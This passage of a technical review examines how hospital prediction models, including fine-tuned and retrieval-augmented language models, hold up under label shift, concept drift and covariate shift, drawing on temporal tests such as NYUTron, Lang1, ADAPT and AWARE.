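A hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the model's own predictions before any new labels arrive, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Suppose that, on old labelled cases, the model flagged 70% of patients with the outcome and 10% of those without it. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If π is the prevalence, the model flags 0.70π + 0.10(1 − π) of all patients, which was 16% when π was 10%. If it now flags 22%, π must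 be 20%.

Lipton and colleagues assume that each outcome still typically presents the same way, that the training data include every outcome that now occurs, and that the model responds differently to different outcomes. The model can otherwise be biased or badly calibrated, although a weak model gives a less precise estimate.

Saerens and colleagues propose another way to estimate the new prevalence. Their program corrects each new patient's estimated probability for an assumed prevalence, then uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next assumed prevalence, and repeats both steps until the figure settles. They tested it with a small neural network trained on artificial data in which half the cases were positive. When the true prevalence in new data was 10%, their method estimated 14.7%, against 18.1% for a method based on error rates like the one above. Correcting the network's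 outputs with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they used the true prevalence. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the model on held-out training data before using this procedure.

The risk with all these corrections is applying them to the wrong kind of shift. The share of flagged patients could also rise from 16% to 22% because the hospital has begun to admit sicker patients. That would be covariate shift, and the old estimate of 25% would still be right for this patient. Telling the two explanations apart requires labelled data, but a modest amount is enough. Among 100 recent patients with an old estimate of 25%, about 43 would have the outcome under label shift and about 25 under covariate shift.

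### Concept drift: old labels, new rules

Label shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which is 2.25 in the example. Concept drift can raise the risk for some patients and leave it unchanged or lower it for others, so no single factor corrects it.

Suppose a medical society lowers the blood-test threshold for diagnosing a hypothetical disease from 140 to 130. A patient with a result of 135 did not have the disease last year but has it now. A frozen model that learned the old threshold will be wrong about everyone from 130 to 139 and right about everyone else. If 15% of patients fall in that range, its accuracy drops by 15 points, and the hospital will see no change in the patients' records that could alert it to the problem.

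Retrieving from a bank of old cases would repeat the mistake. The 20 patients most similar to the new one have results close to 135, and all 20 are labeled "no disease", so the estimated probability of disease is 0% when the correct answer is 100%. Retrieving more cases like these would not help. A more precise retriever can even do worse than a less precise one, which might include a few patients above 140 who are labeled as having the disease.

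A single sentence in the prompt, "diagnose the disease at 130 or above", states the whole change and covers every patient. It works only if the rule determines the answer, the record includes the test result, and the model applies the rule instead of what it learned in training. Old cases in the same prompt could make the model less likely to apply the new rule. In the coin experiments, examples outweighed a written statement, so staff should remove or relabel old cases when they add a new rule.

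More training on last year's diagnoses would only reinforce the old threshold of 140, so fine-tuning needs cases labelled under the new rule. When the label depends on a stored number, a short program can relabel the whole archive in minutes, which also updates the case bank. If the diagnosis depends on a clinician's judgement, someone has to reread the records.

A hospital cannot relabel its old cases when the drift affects outcomes. If better home care now prevents some readmissions, nobody knows which of last year's readmitted patients would have stayed at home with it. The hospital has to wait for new outcomes, and it then faces the same choice as under label shift, between retrieving a few similar recent cases and fine-tuning. The prevalence correction for label shift does not work here, because home care may help some kinds of patient much more than others.

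### Covariate shift

A frozen model that had learned the right answer for every possible record would need no update under covariate shift, because those answers stay the same. Real models learn the right answers well only for the kinds of patient common in their training data, so after a hospital takes over several rural practices, its model may be unreliable for farm workers but as accurate as before for everyone else.

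Fine-tuning on labelled patients from the new practices is the obvious remedy, but the hospital may be able to start without new labels. A standard method, which Lipton and colleagues review, weights each training case by how common such patients are now divided by how common they were in the training data. If rural patients made up 5% of the training data and now make up 25% of admissions, each old rural case counts five times and each of the others 0.79 times. The method fails if the training data contain no rural patients and is unreliable if they contain very few.

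Old labels remain correct under covariate shift, so there is no reason to remove old cases from a case bank. Retrieval should help as long as the bank contains patients like the new ones. If it does not, the retriever will still return the 20 closest matches, however poor they are.

### Proofs about in-context learning

Retrieval also relies on the language model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and a shift can affect that ability. Large language models are too complicated for exact proofs, so theorists study much simpler ones. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) analysed a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to relate the parts of a prompt to each other.

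In their setting, every prompt contains examples of a numerical input x and an answer y, followed by a new x that needs an answer. Each training prompt follows its own linear rule, such as y = 3x in one and y = −2x in the next. The inputs in all of them come from the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that training leads to a particular way of predicting. For a single input variable and long prompts, it is

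prediction = new x · (average of x·y in the prompt) / (average of x² in training)

Suppose that the average of x² in training was 1. If the examples in a prompt follow y = 3x, the average of x·y is 3, so the model correctly predicts three times the new x. If the rule changes to y = 5x, the average becomes 5 and the prediction is again correct. The model can therefore follow a new rule under concept drift without any change to its weights, provided that the examples follow that rule too. The new patient can also be unusual compared with those in the examples, if the prompt contains enough examples.

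A change in the examples' inputs, by contrast, can cause errors. If all the inputs double in size, the average of x² in the prompt becomes 4, and under y = 3x the average of x·y becomes 12. The model still divides by 1, the average from training, so it predicts 12 times the new x instead of three times. Scaling the inputs by c makes the prediction c² times the correct value. Ordinary linear regression avoids this error because it divides by the average of x² in the prompt.

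Training the one-layer model on prompts with different spreads of inputs did not solve the problem. In one case that Zhang and colleagues worked out, the average prediction was a third of the correct value. They also trained larger networks, with the architecture of the early language model GPT-2, on the same kind of task. These networks did better under moderate changes in the inputs, and training on varied inputs made them more robust. They were still less accurate than ordinary regression when the variance of the inputs was nine times larger, and their errors jumped when a prompt contained more examples than the prompts in training.

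Other experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, gave similar results. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a transformer still worked to some extent when the inputs were halved or doubled, but not with much larger changes. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that transformers handled such shifts better when the spread of inputs varied from one training sequence to the next.

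These results are about networks trained only on regression problems, while hospital language models are trained on a wide range of text. For example, switching glucose results from mg/dL to mmol/L divides every number by 18, which would ruin the one-layer model's predictions, but a language model can use the unit given in the text. Still, the proof gives a reason to test for covariate shift in retrieval systems, because how a model uses new examples depends on weights that reflect its old inputs.

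### When retrieved cases are noisy

The worked example assumed that all k retrieved patients were equally similar to the new one. In a real case bank, the twentieth match is worse than the first. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to the one-layer linear model to find out how this decline in similarity affects the error. The prompt contains ordinary examples and n retrieved ones, whose inputs lie close to the new input. The weights are frozen, the inputs and noise have bell-shaped distributions, and every retrieved label follows the current rule apart from random noise. The last assumption excludes concept drift, so the results describe a case bank with no outdated labels.

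Guo and colleagues divide the error into chance error, systematic error and noise that no method can remove. If all the retrieved labels are equally noisy, the chance error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the systematic error remains, so the total levels off. This resembles the failure under covariate shift. Retrieved cases cluster around the new patient, so their spread differs from that of the training examples, and the frozen weights do not adjust for the difference. There is a best number of cases to retrieve, and it hardly depends on how many ordinary examples the prompt contains.

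If the noise grows with distance from the new patient, extra cases can increase the error. If it grows quickly enough, the error increases without limit as more cases are added. Guo and colleagues saw a milder version of this with two language models on general-knowledge questions. The first retrieved question-and-answer examples raised accuracy considerably, but later ones lowered it. The change came at around 20 examples on one set of questions and around 10 on the other. Retrieved Wikipedia passages raised accuracy more slowly but kept raising it, perhaps because Wikipedia is so large that even later matches were relevant.

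Close matches may be harder to find in hospital records. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models for tables of patient data, points out that irrelevant variables distort similarity and that when an outcome is rare, most retrieved patients will not have it.

In more recent theoretical work, *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, Lad and Hao (2026) study retrieval during training. They consider a developer with a small set of cases from the task of interest and several larger datasets, only one of which follows the same rule as the small set. A retriever chooses one of the larger datasets, and the developer fits a linear model to that dataset and the small set together. For a hospital, the small set could be this month's cases and the larger datasets cases from past years.

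Suppose that the model has 20 variables, the small set has 50 cases and each larger dataset has 200. By Lad and Hao's formulas, fitting the 50 cases alone adds an error of 0.69 times the noise variance. Adding the right dataset cuts this to 0.09. A wrong dataset whose rule differs by twice the noise's standard deviation adds at least 2.56 to that 0.09. Retrieval can beat the small set alone only if it picks a wrong dataset less than about 24% of the time. Lad and Hao prove that such mistakes become rare when the rules differ clearly and the datasets are large. Gradual drift is harder to detect because last year's rule is close to this year's, but that closeness also means a wrong choice adds less error.

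Lad and Hao also compared two ways of using retrieved cases whose noise grows with distance. As more cases were added, the error kept falling with ordinary regression but grew without limit with the plain average that an untrained linear attention layer computes, even when the retriever had chosen the right dataset. In simulations, giving less weight to unreliable cases removed the problem, but they leave open whether a trained attention layer would learn this weighting. They assume linear rules and inputs that follow a bell curve, and they tested the theory only on simulated data.

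*C-RAG* (Kang et al., 2024) provides a more general guarantee, based on an upper limit on a model's error that developers calculate from held-out cases. Kang et al. prove that retrieval lowers this limit if both the retriever and the language model are good enough, and they extend the limit itself to test data that differ from the held-out cases. Their results do not establish whether a retriever remains good enough as hospital data change.

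### How the retriever ages

The retriever's embedding model learned which texts belong together from data that end at some date, and adding documents to the store does not update its weights. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the result as silent degradation, in which the embeddings match queries to documents less and less well as language and facts change. The failure gives no signal because the search always returns its closest matches, even when they are poor.

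New drugs are one likely cause. An embedding model splits an unfamiliar name into fragments, so it may place a new drug near drugs with similar names instead of drugs that treat the same disease. New diseases create a similar problem. The word "COVID-19" was not in the training data of a 2019 embedding model, so the model would probably have placed the first COVID-19 patients among those with other viral pneumonias, whose outcomes could be very different.

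New note templates can mislead the retriever in another way. Shah and colleagues point out that when a text is represented as a single vector, its dominant themes obscure its details. If every note in a new template has the same headings and standard phrases, the retriever may match patients by template instead of by illness. It would then favour recent cases that match the patient poorly, even though their recency could look like an advantage.

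Misplaced cases pull the estimate towards the average risk. In the worked example, suppose six of the 20 retrieved cases are effectively random recent patients, whose average risk is 20%. The expected estimate then falls from 43% to 36%, even though every label in the bank is recent and correct.

The language model may not have been trained on a new drug either, but a retrieved passage can supply the missing information. The retriever has to find that passage without this help. Adding a keyword search helps, although it will miss notes that use a different name for the same drug. To fix the retriever itself, the hospital has to retrain or replace the embedding model and embed the whole store again. To know when this is necessary, staff can keep a list of test questions with known correct documents, add questions about new drugs and diseases as they appear, and regularly check how many of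 those documents the search still finds.

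## Tests of fine-tuned models on later years of hospital data

Theory predicts that a fine-tuned model will lose accuracy as hospital data change, but not how much or how quickly. Researchers measure the loss by training a model on data from one period and testing it on patients from a later one. Few of these tests involve language models, and the results vary widely.

### From NYUTron to Lang1

In 2023 a team at NYU Langone introduced NYUTron, a language model with only 109 million weights. The team trained it on 4.1 billion words of the hospital system's notes, then fine-tuned it to predict readmission and four other outcomes. For readmission, testing the model on notes drawn at random from the training years overstated how well it would perform later. Its AUROC was 0.841 on those notes but 0.802 on notes from the second half of 2021, after the training period ended.

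Jiang and colleagues built a successor called Lang1, in sizes of 100 million, one billion and seven billion weights. They trained it on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's notes and reports, written between 2003 and 2023, mixed with text from a web collection of 627 billion tokens. This first stage, called pretraining, comes before any training on labelled data and cost about $180,000 for the one-billion-weight model. They also created a benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. Its five tasks are predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay and denial of the insurance claim, and estimating a score for chronic illness.

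Most of the tasks use the same periods as readmission, with labelled training notes from 2013 to May 2021 and temporal test sets from late 2021 and 2024. The 2024 readmission set has 97,586 notes, and by then the newest training label was more than two and a half years old. Insurance denial has a shorter training period, from May 2021 to February 2022, and its temporal test sets are from March and April 2022 and from January 2024.

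Jiang and colleagues first tested models on the 2024 notes with zero-shot prompting, meaning no fine-tuning and no examples in the prompt. The models included GPT-4o, the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 and several smaller ones. The best AUROC for death in hospital was 0.942, so a general model could predict this outcome well from the admission note alone. On the other four tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.366 to 0.717. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a model tended to rank patients in the wrong order.

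Fine-tuning helped on every task. The fine-tuned Lang1 with one billion weights beat the best zero-shot result by 0.017 for death in hospital and by 0.237 for insurance denial. It also beat two fine-tuned general models, one of similar size and one with 70 billion weights, by 0.036 to 0.068. The larger gain for insurance denial makes sense because general text contains plenty about who is likely to die but very little about which claims a New York insurer will refuse. A 2026 revision by Jiang and colleagues reports the same overall pattern.

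These results are good evidence that labels can stay useful for years. A model fitted to labels from 2013 to 2021 was more accurate in 2024 than much larger models that had not been given the hospital's outcomes. However, no model received retrieved guidelines or similar past cases, so the results do not show whether a case bank could have made the larger models as accurate. The newest of the zero-shot models, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025, and later ones may do better.

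Jiang and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models, NYUTron and the one-billion-parameter Lang1, performed worse the later the test notes were written, though not to the same degree. By 2024, Lang1's AUROC for readmission was 0.765. A change in the readmission rate cannot explain the decline, because the rate was 10.9% in the training notes and 11.3% in 2024. The remaining possible explanations are covariate shift and concept drift. The study did not include a model trained on 2024 labels, which would help to tell whether the old patterns no longer held or the newer patients were harder to predict.

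A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop in AUROC. On the 2024 notes, Lang1 predicted readmission better for children than for adults, and worst for patients aged 85 to 90. If a hospital admits more very old patients, the model's overall AUROC can fall even if it predicts as well as before within each age group.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Lang1 did well only because its training data included records from some of the 2024 patients. When they excluded these patients, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.765 to 0.770. The excluded patients were on average 13 years older than the rest, which may have made their outcomes harder to predict.

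### Larger models and newer text

Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger models pretrained on more recent clinical text are more robust over time. They kept the labelled readmission notes the same and varied the pretraining. Adding hospital text up to 2023 improved the one-billion-weight model's AUROC on the 2024 notes but did not help the 100-million-weight model. If the newer text caused the improvement, a hospital could keep a model partly up to date with unlabelled notes, which it can use without waiting 30 days for a label or having a clinician provide one.

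The experiment does not isolate the effect of the text's age, though. The newer collection also went back further, to 2003, covered more types of note and contained 14.5 times as many words, and any of these differences could have helped. The comparison used only one test year, so it shows that the larger model was more accurate in 2024 but not that it declined more slowly.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues also bears on the choice between many old labels and fewer recent ones, although it varied the hospital instead of the year. They fine-tuned models on labels from either Boston or New York, then tested them on intensive care patients from Boston. Lang1 predicted readmission slightly better with the Boston labels, by 0.012. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of similar size, did better with the New York labels, by 0.025, because there were 8.6 times as many. When the team cut the New York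 set to the size of the Boston set, the two gave similar results. A model pretrained on clinical text may therefore do well with a few closely matched labels, whereas a general model may need many, even if they match less well. If the same holds across years, clinical pretraining would make it easier to discard old cases.

### How much the decline varies

Pretraining may also protect models that do not read text. Researchers at Stanford pretrained models on the sequences of diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures in patients' records from 2009 to 2012. Some of these models have the same transformer architecture as language models. The researchers used the models' summaries of each patient to predict death in hospital, a long stay, readmission and transfer to intensive care, and compared the results with those of a logistic regression on counts of the same kinds of codes. The logistic regression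 declined noticeably on only some of the tasks. On those, its AUROC fell by about 7% on average after five to nine years, against about 3% for the pretrained transformer. But in the later years, the pretrained models' risk estimates for death and readmission were less well calibrated than those of the logistic regression.

In Hong Kong, even ten-year-old training data remained useful. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) used a model built from decision trees, not a language model, to make predictions from measurements taken in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They trained a separate version on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the AUROC was 0.852 with 2008 training data, 0.878 with 2017 data and 0.881, the highest, with 2013 data. The average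 error in predicted length of stay was 2.72 days with 2008 data and only slightly lower, 2.62 days, with 2017 data.

The inputs probably explain much of this stability. Age, level of consciousness and urine output were the strongest predictors of death, and their meaning does not depend on note templates or billing codes. A language model that reads notes relies on wording, which changes much more easily. The temporal test also measured ranking, not calibration, and calibration can worsen even when ranking does not. An older risk score, APACHE IV, overestimated deaths in Hong Kong's intensive care units between 2008 and 2018, although it ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.875).

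In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025) studied 270 infections with *Acinetobacter*, a hospital bacterium, in Romania and predicted which would resist every antibiotic tested. They used models for tabular data, not language models. AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on cases from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on cases from 2024, when the share of fully resistant infections had fallen from 76% to 38%. Adding the first fifth of the 2024 cases to the training data did not help; AUROC on the rest was 0.584.

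The halved prevalence cannot fully explain the fall in performance, because label shift alone does not change AUROC. The figures are also doubtful, because Luchian and colleagues give the number of 2024 cases as 60 in some places and 93 in others. The inputs included results for 25 antibiotics, which directly determine the outcome, so a sound model should have been almost perfect in every year. The fall to near guessing may therefore be due to small numbers or faulty data handling as much as to any change in the bacteria. The failed update is also weak evidence, since a fifth of either total is fewer than 20 cases.

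One study that used language models, without fine-tuning them, found no decline. In *Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used models with eight billion weights to turn each record from 7,543 patients in Beijing into a vector. They then trained a small classifier on the vectors and laboratory results to distinguish autoimmune disease, drug-induced injury and hepatitis B. They measured its performance with F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over the categories, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

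When Zhang and colleagues split the cases at random, macro-F1 was about 0.84 with the language model's vectors and 0.79 with laboratory results alone. When they trained on cases from 2010 to 2019 and tested on cases from 2020 to 2025, it was 0.85 to 0.86 with the vectors and 0.80 with laboratory results alone. Neither approach did worse on the later cases, and the text added about as much as it had with the random split.

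However, the data preparation removed much of the drift that a hospital would face. A senior liver specialist reviewed every past case against current diagnostic criteria, and the team excluded cases that no longer met them. This made the labels consistent across 15 years. The language models were also recent, so the split separated old labels from new ones but did not test whether an old language model would work on new notes. The result still suggests that a hospital could keep the language model frozen, have an expert relabel the archive, and retrain only a small classifier.

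### Adapting with few or no new labels

Several teams have tried to adapt models without waiting for new labels. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, tested a method called KARITA on assigning the 50 most common diagnostic codes to discharge summaries from the Boston hospital. They fine-tuned Longformer, a language model for long documents, on notes from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on notes from 2017 to 2019.

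KARITA is a fine-tuning method that uses retrieval to choose its training data. It first flags a new note as unfamiliar if the model's code predictions are uncertain, the note's vector is far from those of the old notes, or the note contains medical terms that were rare in the earlier period. For each flagged note, it retrieves the three most similar old notes, whose correct codes are known. It then replaces some of the terms in these old notes with synonyms from a medical thesaurus and trains the model further on the result, rather than putting the retrieved notes in a prompt.

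| Model | Labels used in training | Macro-F1 on 2017–2019 notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | Old | 40.7 |
| Old model, trained on its notes in date order | Old | 43.1 |
| Old model, adapted with KARITA | Old | 52.1 |
| New model | 2017–2019 | 65.8 |

KARITA recovered a little under half of the gap between the old model and one trained on labels from the later period. Other methods that need no new labels did much worse. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the old model's guesses about the new notes, the score did not improve. Two other methods adjust a model to make its predictions on new notes more confident, which can reinforce an outdated model's mistakes. They lowered the score to 36.7% and 28.0%.

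It is less clear why KARITA worked. When Liu and colleagues retrieved dissimilar old notes instead of close matches, macro-F1 was still 50.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding similar cases. Some of it may have come from more training, and the comparison did not include an old model trained for longer on its original notes. The team also adapted KARITA to the same unlabelled notes they then tested it on. A hospital could do this with a backlog of notes awaiting codes, but not with a note that has only just arrived.

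The 25-point gap between the old and new models also overstates how much the old one had declined. The old model scored only 47.5% on notes from its own period, so it lost about 7 points over the years. The rest of the gap arose because a model trained and tested on the later period did far better than one trained and tested on the earlier period. This may be partly because the early notes originally carried ICD-9 codes, which the team converted to ICD-10 automatically, and few of the old codes have an exact equivalent. Retrieving old notes cannot correct imprecise labels, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle changes in what a label means.

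Another approach is to plan for some drift when building the model. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a method called ADAPT and used it to predict which mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, would attempt suicide within a year. The models were logistic regressions on coded records, not language models. With ADAPT, a hospital needs labels from the current year to build the model, but none afterwards.

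ADAPT first fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. Each model is a list of coefficients, one for each risk factor. ADAPT then considers weighted mixtures of these lists as possible descriptions of the future, and discards those that predict poorly for a held-out group of current patients. It then finds the coefficients whose worst error across the remaining possible futures is smallest. It needs only the coefficients from earlier years, so a hospital does not have to keep or share patient records from those years.

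Xiong and colleagues compared each ageing model with a new one made by the same method in the year of the test. They measured the loss after Δ years as

loss(Δ) = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of model Δ years old) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

averaged over the available years. Dividing by the distance from 0.5 expresses the loss as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing.

| Method | AUROC in the year of training (mean) | Loss after 8 years |
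|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% |
| All past years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| Newest year only | 0.763 | over 17% |
| Worst case over all mixtures, none discarded | 0.730 | 5.2% |

The last method shows why accuracy and durability need to be measured separately. It lost the least over eight years but was the least accurate to start with, because it guarded against unlikely futures. ADAPT declined a little more but remained much more useful. For a new model with an AUROC of 0.80, losing 7.7% of the margin above 0.5 (chance) would lower the AUROC to 0.777, and losing 12.1% would lower it to 0.764.

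Models trained only on the newest year declined fastest in performance. Xiong and colleagues found that these models' coefficients varied widely from year to year, which suggests that the models had learned temporary patterns. When the team applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, ADAPT again had the highest AUROC in the year of training and lost only 2.6% over two years, compared with 11.5% for models trained on the newest year.

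ADAPT can prepare a model only for futures that resemble some mixture of the past. Xiong and colleagues say it would not be enough on its own for an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic. Their evaluation sample included 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one, which made attempts far more common than they are in practice, so the results provide little evidence about calibration at the true rate. Xiong and colleagues suggest applying ADAPT to the last layers of a pretrained network, so it might work for language models, but they tested only the simpler models.

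### How often to retrain

The same experiments give some indication of how much a hospital gains by retraining. In the suicide study, a model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888 on patients from 2020, while a model trained only on records up to 2015 had 0.824. The difference of 0.064 reflects four years without retraining, a period that began around the switch to ICD-10 codes. In Hong Kong, by contrast, a model trained on 2013 data did as well on 2018 patients as one trained on 2017 data. Retraining every year would therefore have been worthwhile in the suicide study but nearly pointless in Hong Kong, at least for ranking patients by their risk of death.

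Neither experiment directly compares retraining schedules, such as quarterly and yearly updates, and neither involves a language model. The closest evidence on repeated fine-tuning of language models comes from court decisions. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses 428,000 Ukrainian decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The task was to predict whether a court would grant a claim, dismiss it or grant it in part.

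A general language model with 278 million weights, fine-tuned on pre-war decisions, had a macro-F1 of 67% on decisions from that period and 47% on those since 2022. When the model was fine-tuned on decisions since 2022 instead, it reached 60% on decisions from that period. A larger version with 560 million weights, fine-tuned on pre-war decisions, declined more, from 68% to 41%. Greater size therefore did not protect against drift here, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on hospital notes.

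Ovcharov then fine-tuned the models on the three periods in turn. When trained in chronological order, the general models gained 16.5 to 19.0 points on the newest decisions and 1.8 to 6.2 points on the pre-war ones. When trained in reverse order, they lost 12.2 to 14.3 points on the newest decisions. Models pretrained on legal text forgot earlier training in both orders.

This result gives a hospital only tentative grounds to continue training last year's model on each new year's cases. Ovcharov ran the chronological experiment only twice for each model, and in the main tests all the language models scored well below a simple classifier based on word counts. Ovcharov's explanation is also specific to law, where new statutes mostly add to old ones and recent decisions therefore still contain much of the earlier law. Medical knowledge also mostly accumulates, but doctors sometimes reverse earlier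 advice, as they did on tight glucose control. A model that perfectly retained its earlier training would then retain the wrong advice too.

### What a temporal test cannot show about a live hospital

A temporal test set shows how well a model would have predicted later patients' outcomes if it had run without affecting their care. In real use, staff act on the predictions and change those outcomes. Take the earlier invented example of a readmission model with an AUROC of 0.80, where half of the 320 high-risk patients and 40 of the 680 low-risk patients return. Suppose nurses now phone everyone in the high-risk group and prevent half of their readmissions. Only 80 of the 320 return, and the AUROC drops to 0.70, although the model is as good as before at finding the patients who need a call.

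Retraining on those outcomes could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like these have a 25% risk of readmission, when the risk is 25% only because they receive a call. If the hospital phones only patients with a predicted risk above 40%, it would stop phoning them, and their readmissions would rise again. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received a call and account for this in training, or randomly leave some patients out of the programme for comparison.

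Archived test sets also exclude patients whom a live system would have to handle. Zhao and colleagues removed 33,251 of 140,904 intensive care admissions because some values were missing. The liver study excluded anyone with two competing liver diseases, who are often the hardest to diagnose. If missing values or overlapping diseases become more common over time, tests on the remaining patients will not detect the effect.

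Finally, any archive covers only one period. The Hong Kong records end in March 2019, so they can show how a model's performance changes over ordinary years but not how it would have performed in the pandemic that followed. Testing on several periods is more informative than testing on one, particularly if they include a known disruption such as a change of record system.

A test on later notes can come much closer to live performance than a test on a random split. When NYU Langone ran NYUTron on newly signed discharge notes from January to April 2022, without acting on its predictions, the model's AUROC was 0.787. It had been 0.802 on notes from late 2021 and 0.841 on the random split.

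## Tests of labelled cases supplied at inference time

A hospital can add records of past patients with known outcomes to a model's prompt without changing the model's weights. Several research teams have measured how much this improves the model's answers. Most tested a single period, so their results are evidence about accuracy and only indirectly about keeping up with change.

In 2024 researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict which emergency patients would be admitted. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Researchers Study Generative AI in the Emergency Room*, the records covered more than 864,000 visits to seven hospitals, and 18.5% of the visits led to admission. The researchers compared GPT-4 with an ensemble of trained models. The ensemble included Bio-Clinical-BERT, a small language model, for triage notes and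 XGBoost, a decision-tree model, for structured data such as vital signs.

One test used GPT-4 alone, and another added similar past visits to the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Spotlight Leveraging Generative AI to Predict ER Admissions* describes the setting with the most information, in which the prompt also contained the trained models' risk estimates. TechTarget's *Generative AI predicts hospital admissions from ED visits* gives the scores for GPT-4 alone and for the ensemble.

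| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.79 | 0.48 | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 with similar past visits | 0.82 | 0.56 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 with similar visits and the trained models' estimates | 0.87 | 0.71 | 83.1% |
| Trained ensemble | 0.88 | 0.72 | 82.9% |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well a model finds patients who have an outcome without flagging too many who do not. Random guessing scores roughly the outcome's frequency, here about 0.19, and a perfect model scores 1.

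Adding similar visits to the prompt closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the trained ensemble, by both AUROC and AUPRC. Accuracy exaggerates the improvement, because a program that predicted "not admitted" for everyone would have been right about 81.5% of the time. GPT-4 caught up with the ensemble only when the prompt included the ensemble's predictions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may make better use of the same cases.

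### Learning which patients are similar

Retrieved cases help only if they resemble the new patient in ways that affect the outcome. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* introduces AWARE, a method that learns from labelled data which patients to count as similar. AWARE works with models for tables, not language models, and each patient is a row of test results, diagnoses and other variables. The prediction model receives labelled rows together with the new patient's row and estimates the outcome without changing its weights.

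AWARE trains a separate small network to do the searching. For each patient, the network gives every variable a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the variable by its weight, and condenses the result into a vector. Training pulls patients with the same outcome together and pushes the others apart. For one patient, the loss is

loss = −log[ sum of e^(−d/T) over patients with the same outcome / sum of e^(−d/T) over all other patients ]

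where d is the distance to each of the other patients in the training batch and T sets how quickly a patient's influence fades with distance.

Suppose T = 1 and a readmitted patient has three neighbours: one at distance 2 who was also readmitted, and two at distance 1 who were not. The readmitted neighbour contributes 0.14 to a total of 0.87, so the loss is 1.86. If training moves that neighbour to distance 1 and the other two to distance 2, the loss falls to 0.55.

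AWARE also gives rare outcomes more weight during training, averages several search networks, and adds a small trained component that adapts the rows to the frozen prediction model. In tests that added the parts one at a time on two large sets of intensive care records, most of the improvement came from the learned similarity and the extra weight on rare outcomes. With the simplest predictor, which uses only the outcomes of the nearest patients, the full search method raised AUPRC by about 140% on one set.

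Retrieving similar patients can make predictions less accurate if the search is poor. On one of two tasks in a private set of hospital records, a tabular model without retrieval had an AUROC of 0.828. A similar model that received the nearest patients by ordinary distance scored 0.706, and AWARE, which learns the similarity measure, raised this to 0.843. The best network that the researchers trained specifically for the task scored 0.834. Learned similarity can therefore make a frozen model about as accurate as one trained for the task.

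The amount of labelled data also mattered. With about 1,000 patients, the models that learn from examples in the prompt did best. Beyond about 10,000, trained networks matched or beat several of these models when they were used without AWARE. If this holds for recent cases, a case bank would be most useful soon after a change, when a hospital has few new labels, and less useful once it has enough to train on.

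The researchers did not test AWARE on later years, and they list temporal shift among the evaluations still needed. They did test a form of label shift in one stress test, where they kept the test patients the same but made the outcome rarer among the 10,000 labelled patients, from one in six to about one in 500 (about 20 patients). AUPRC generally fell for all methods, but AWARE's advantage over the same models without it grew from 1.6% to more than 12%.

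This suggests that AWARE helps find the few relevant cases in an unbalanced bank. The result does not show whether the risk estimates were accurate, because AUPRC, like AUROC, depends only on ranking. Label shift mainly harms calibration, which neither metric measures.

Concept drift could be harder for AWARE to handle because it learns similarity from past labels. In the earlier example, a diagnostic threshold falls from 140 to 130. Training on the old labels would place a patient with a result of 135 close to patients at 120, since neither had the disease. After the change, the search would still mix the two groups, even in a bank of newly labelled cases, and counting outcomes among the retrieved patients would give the wrong answer for many people. A prediction model that also sees their test results might work out the new threshold, but a hospital would have to test this before relying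 on it. The hospital may therefore need to retrain the search network to keep the system current, even if the prediction model never changes.

### Mismatched banks and wrong labels

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MedICL*, tested what happens when the examples are unsuitable. They used LLaVA-Med, a model with seven billion weights that answers questions about medical images, without changing its weights. Each prompt contained a new image and question, along with example images, questions and correct answers.

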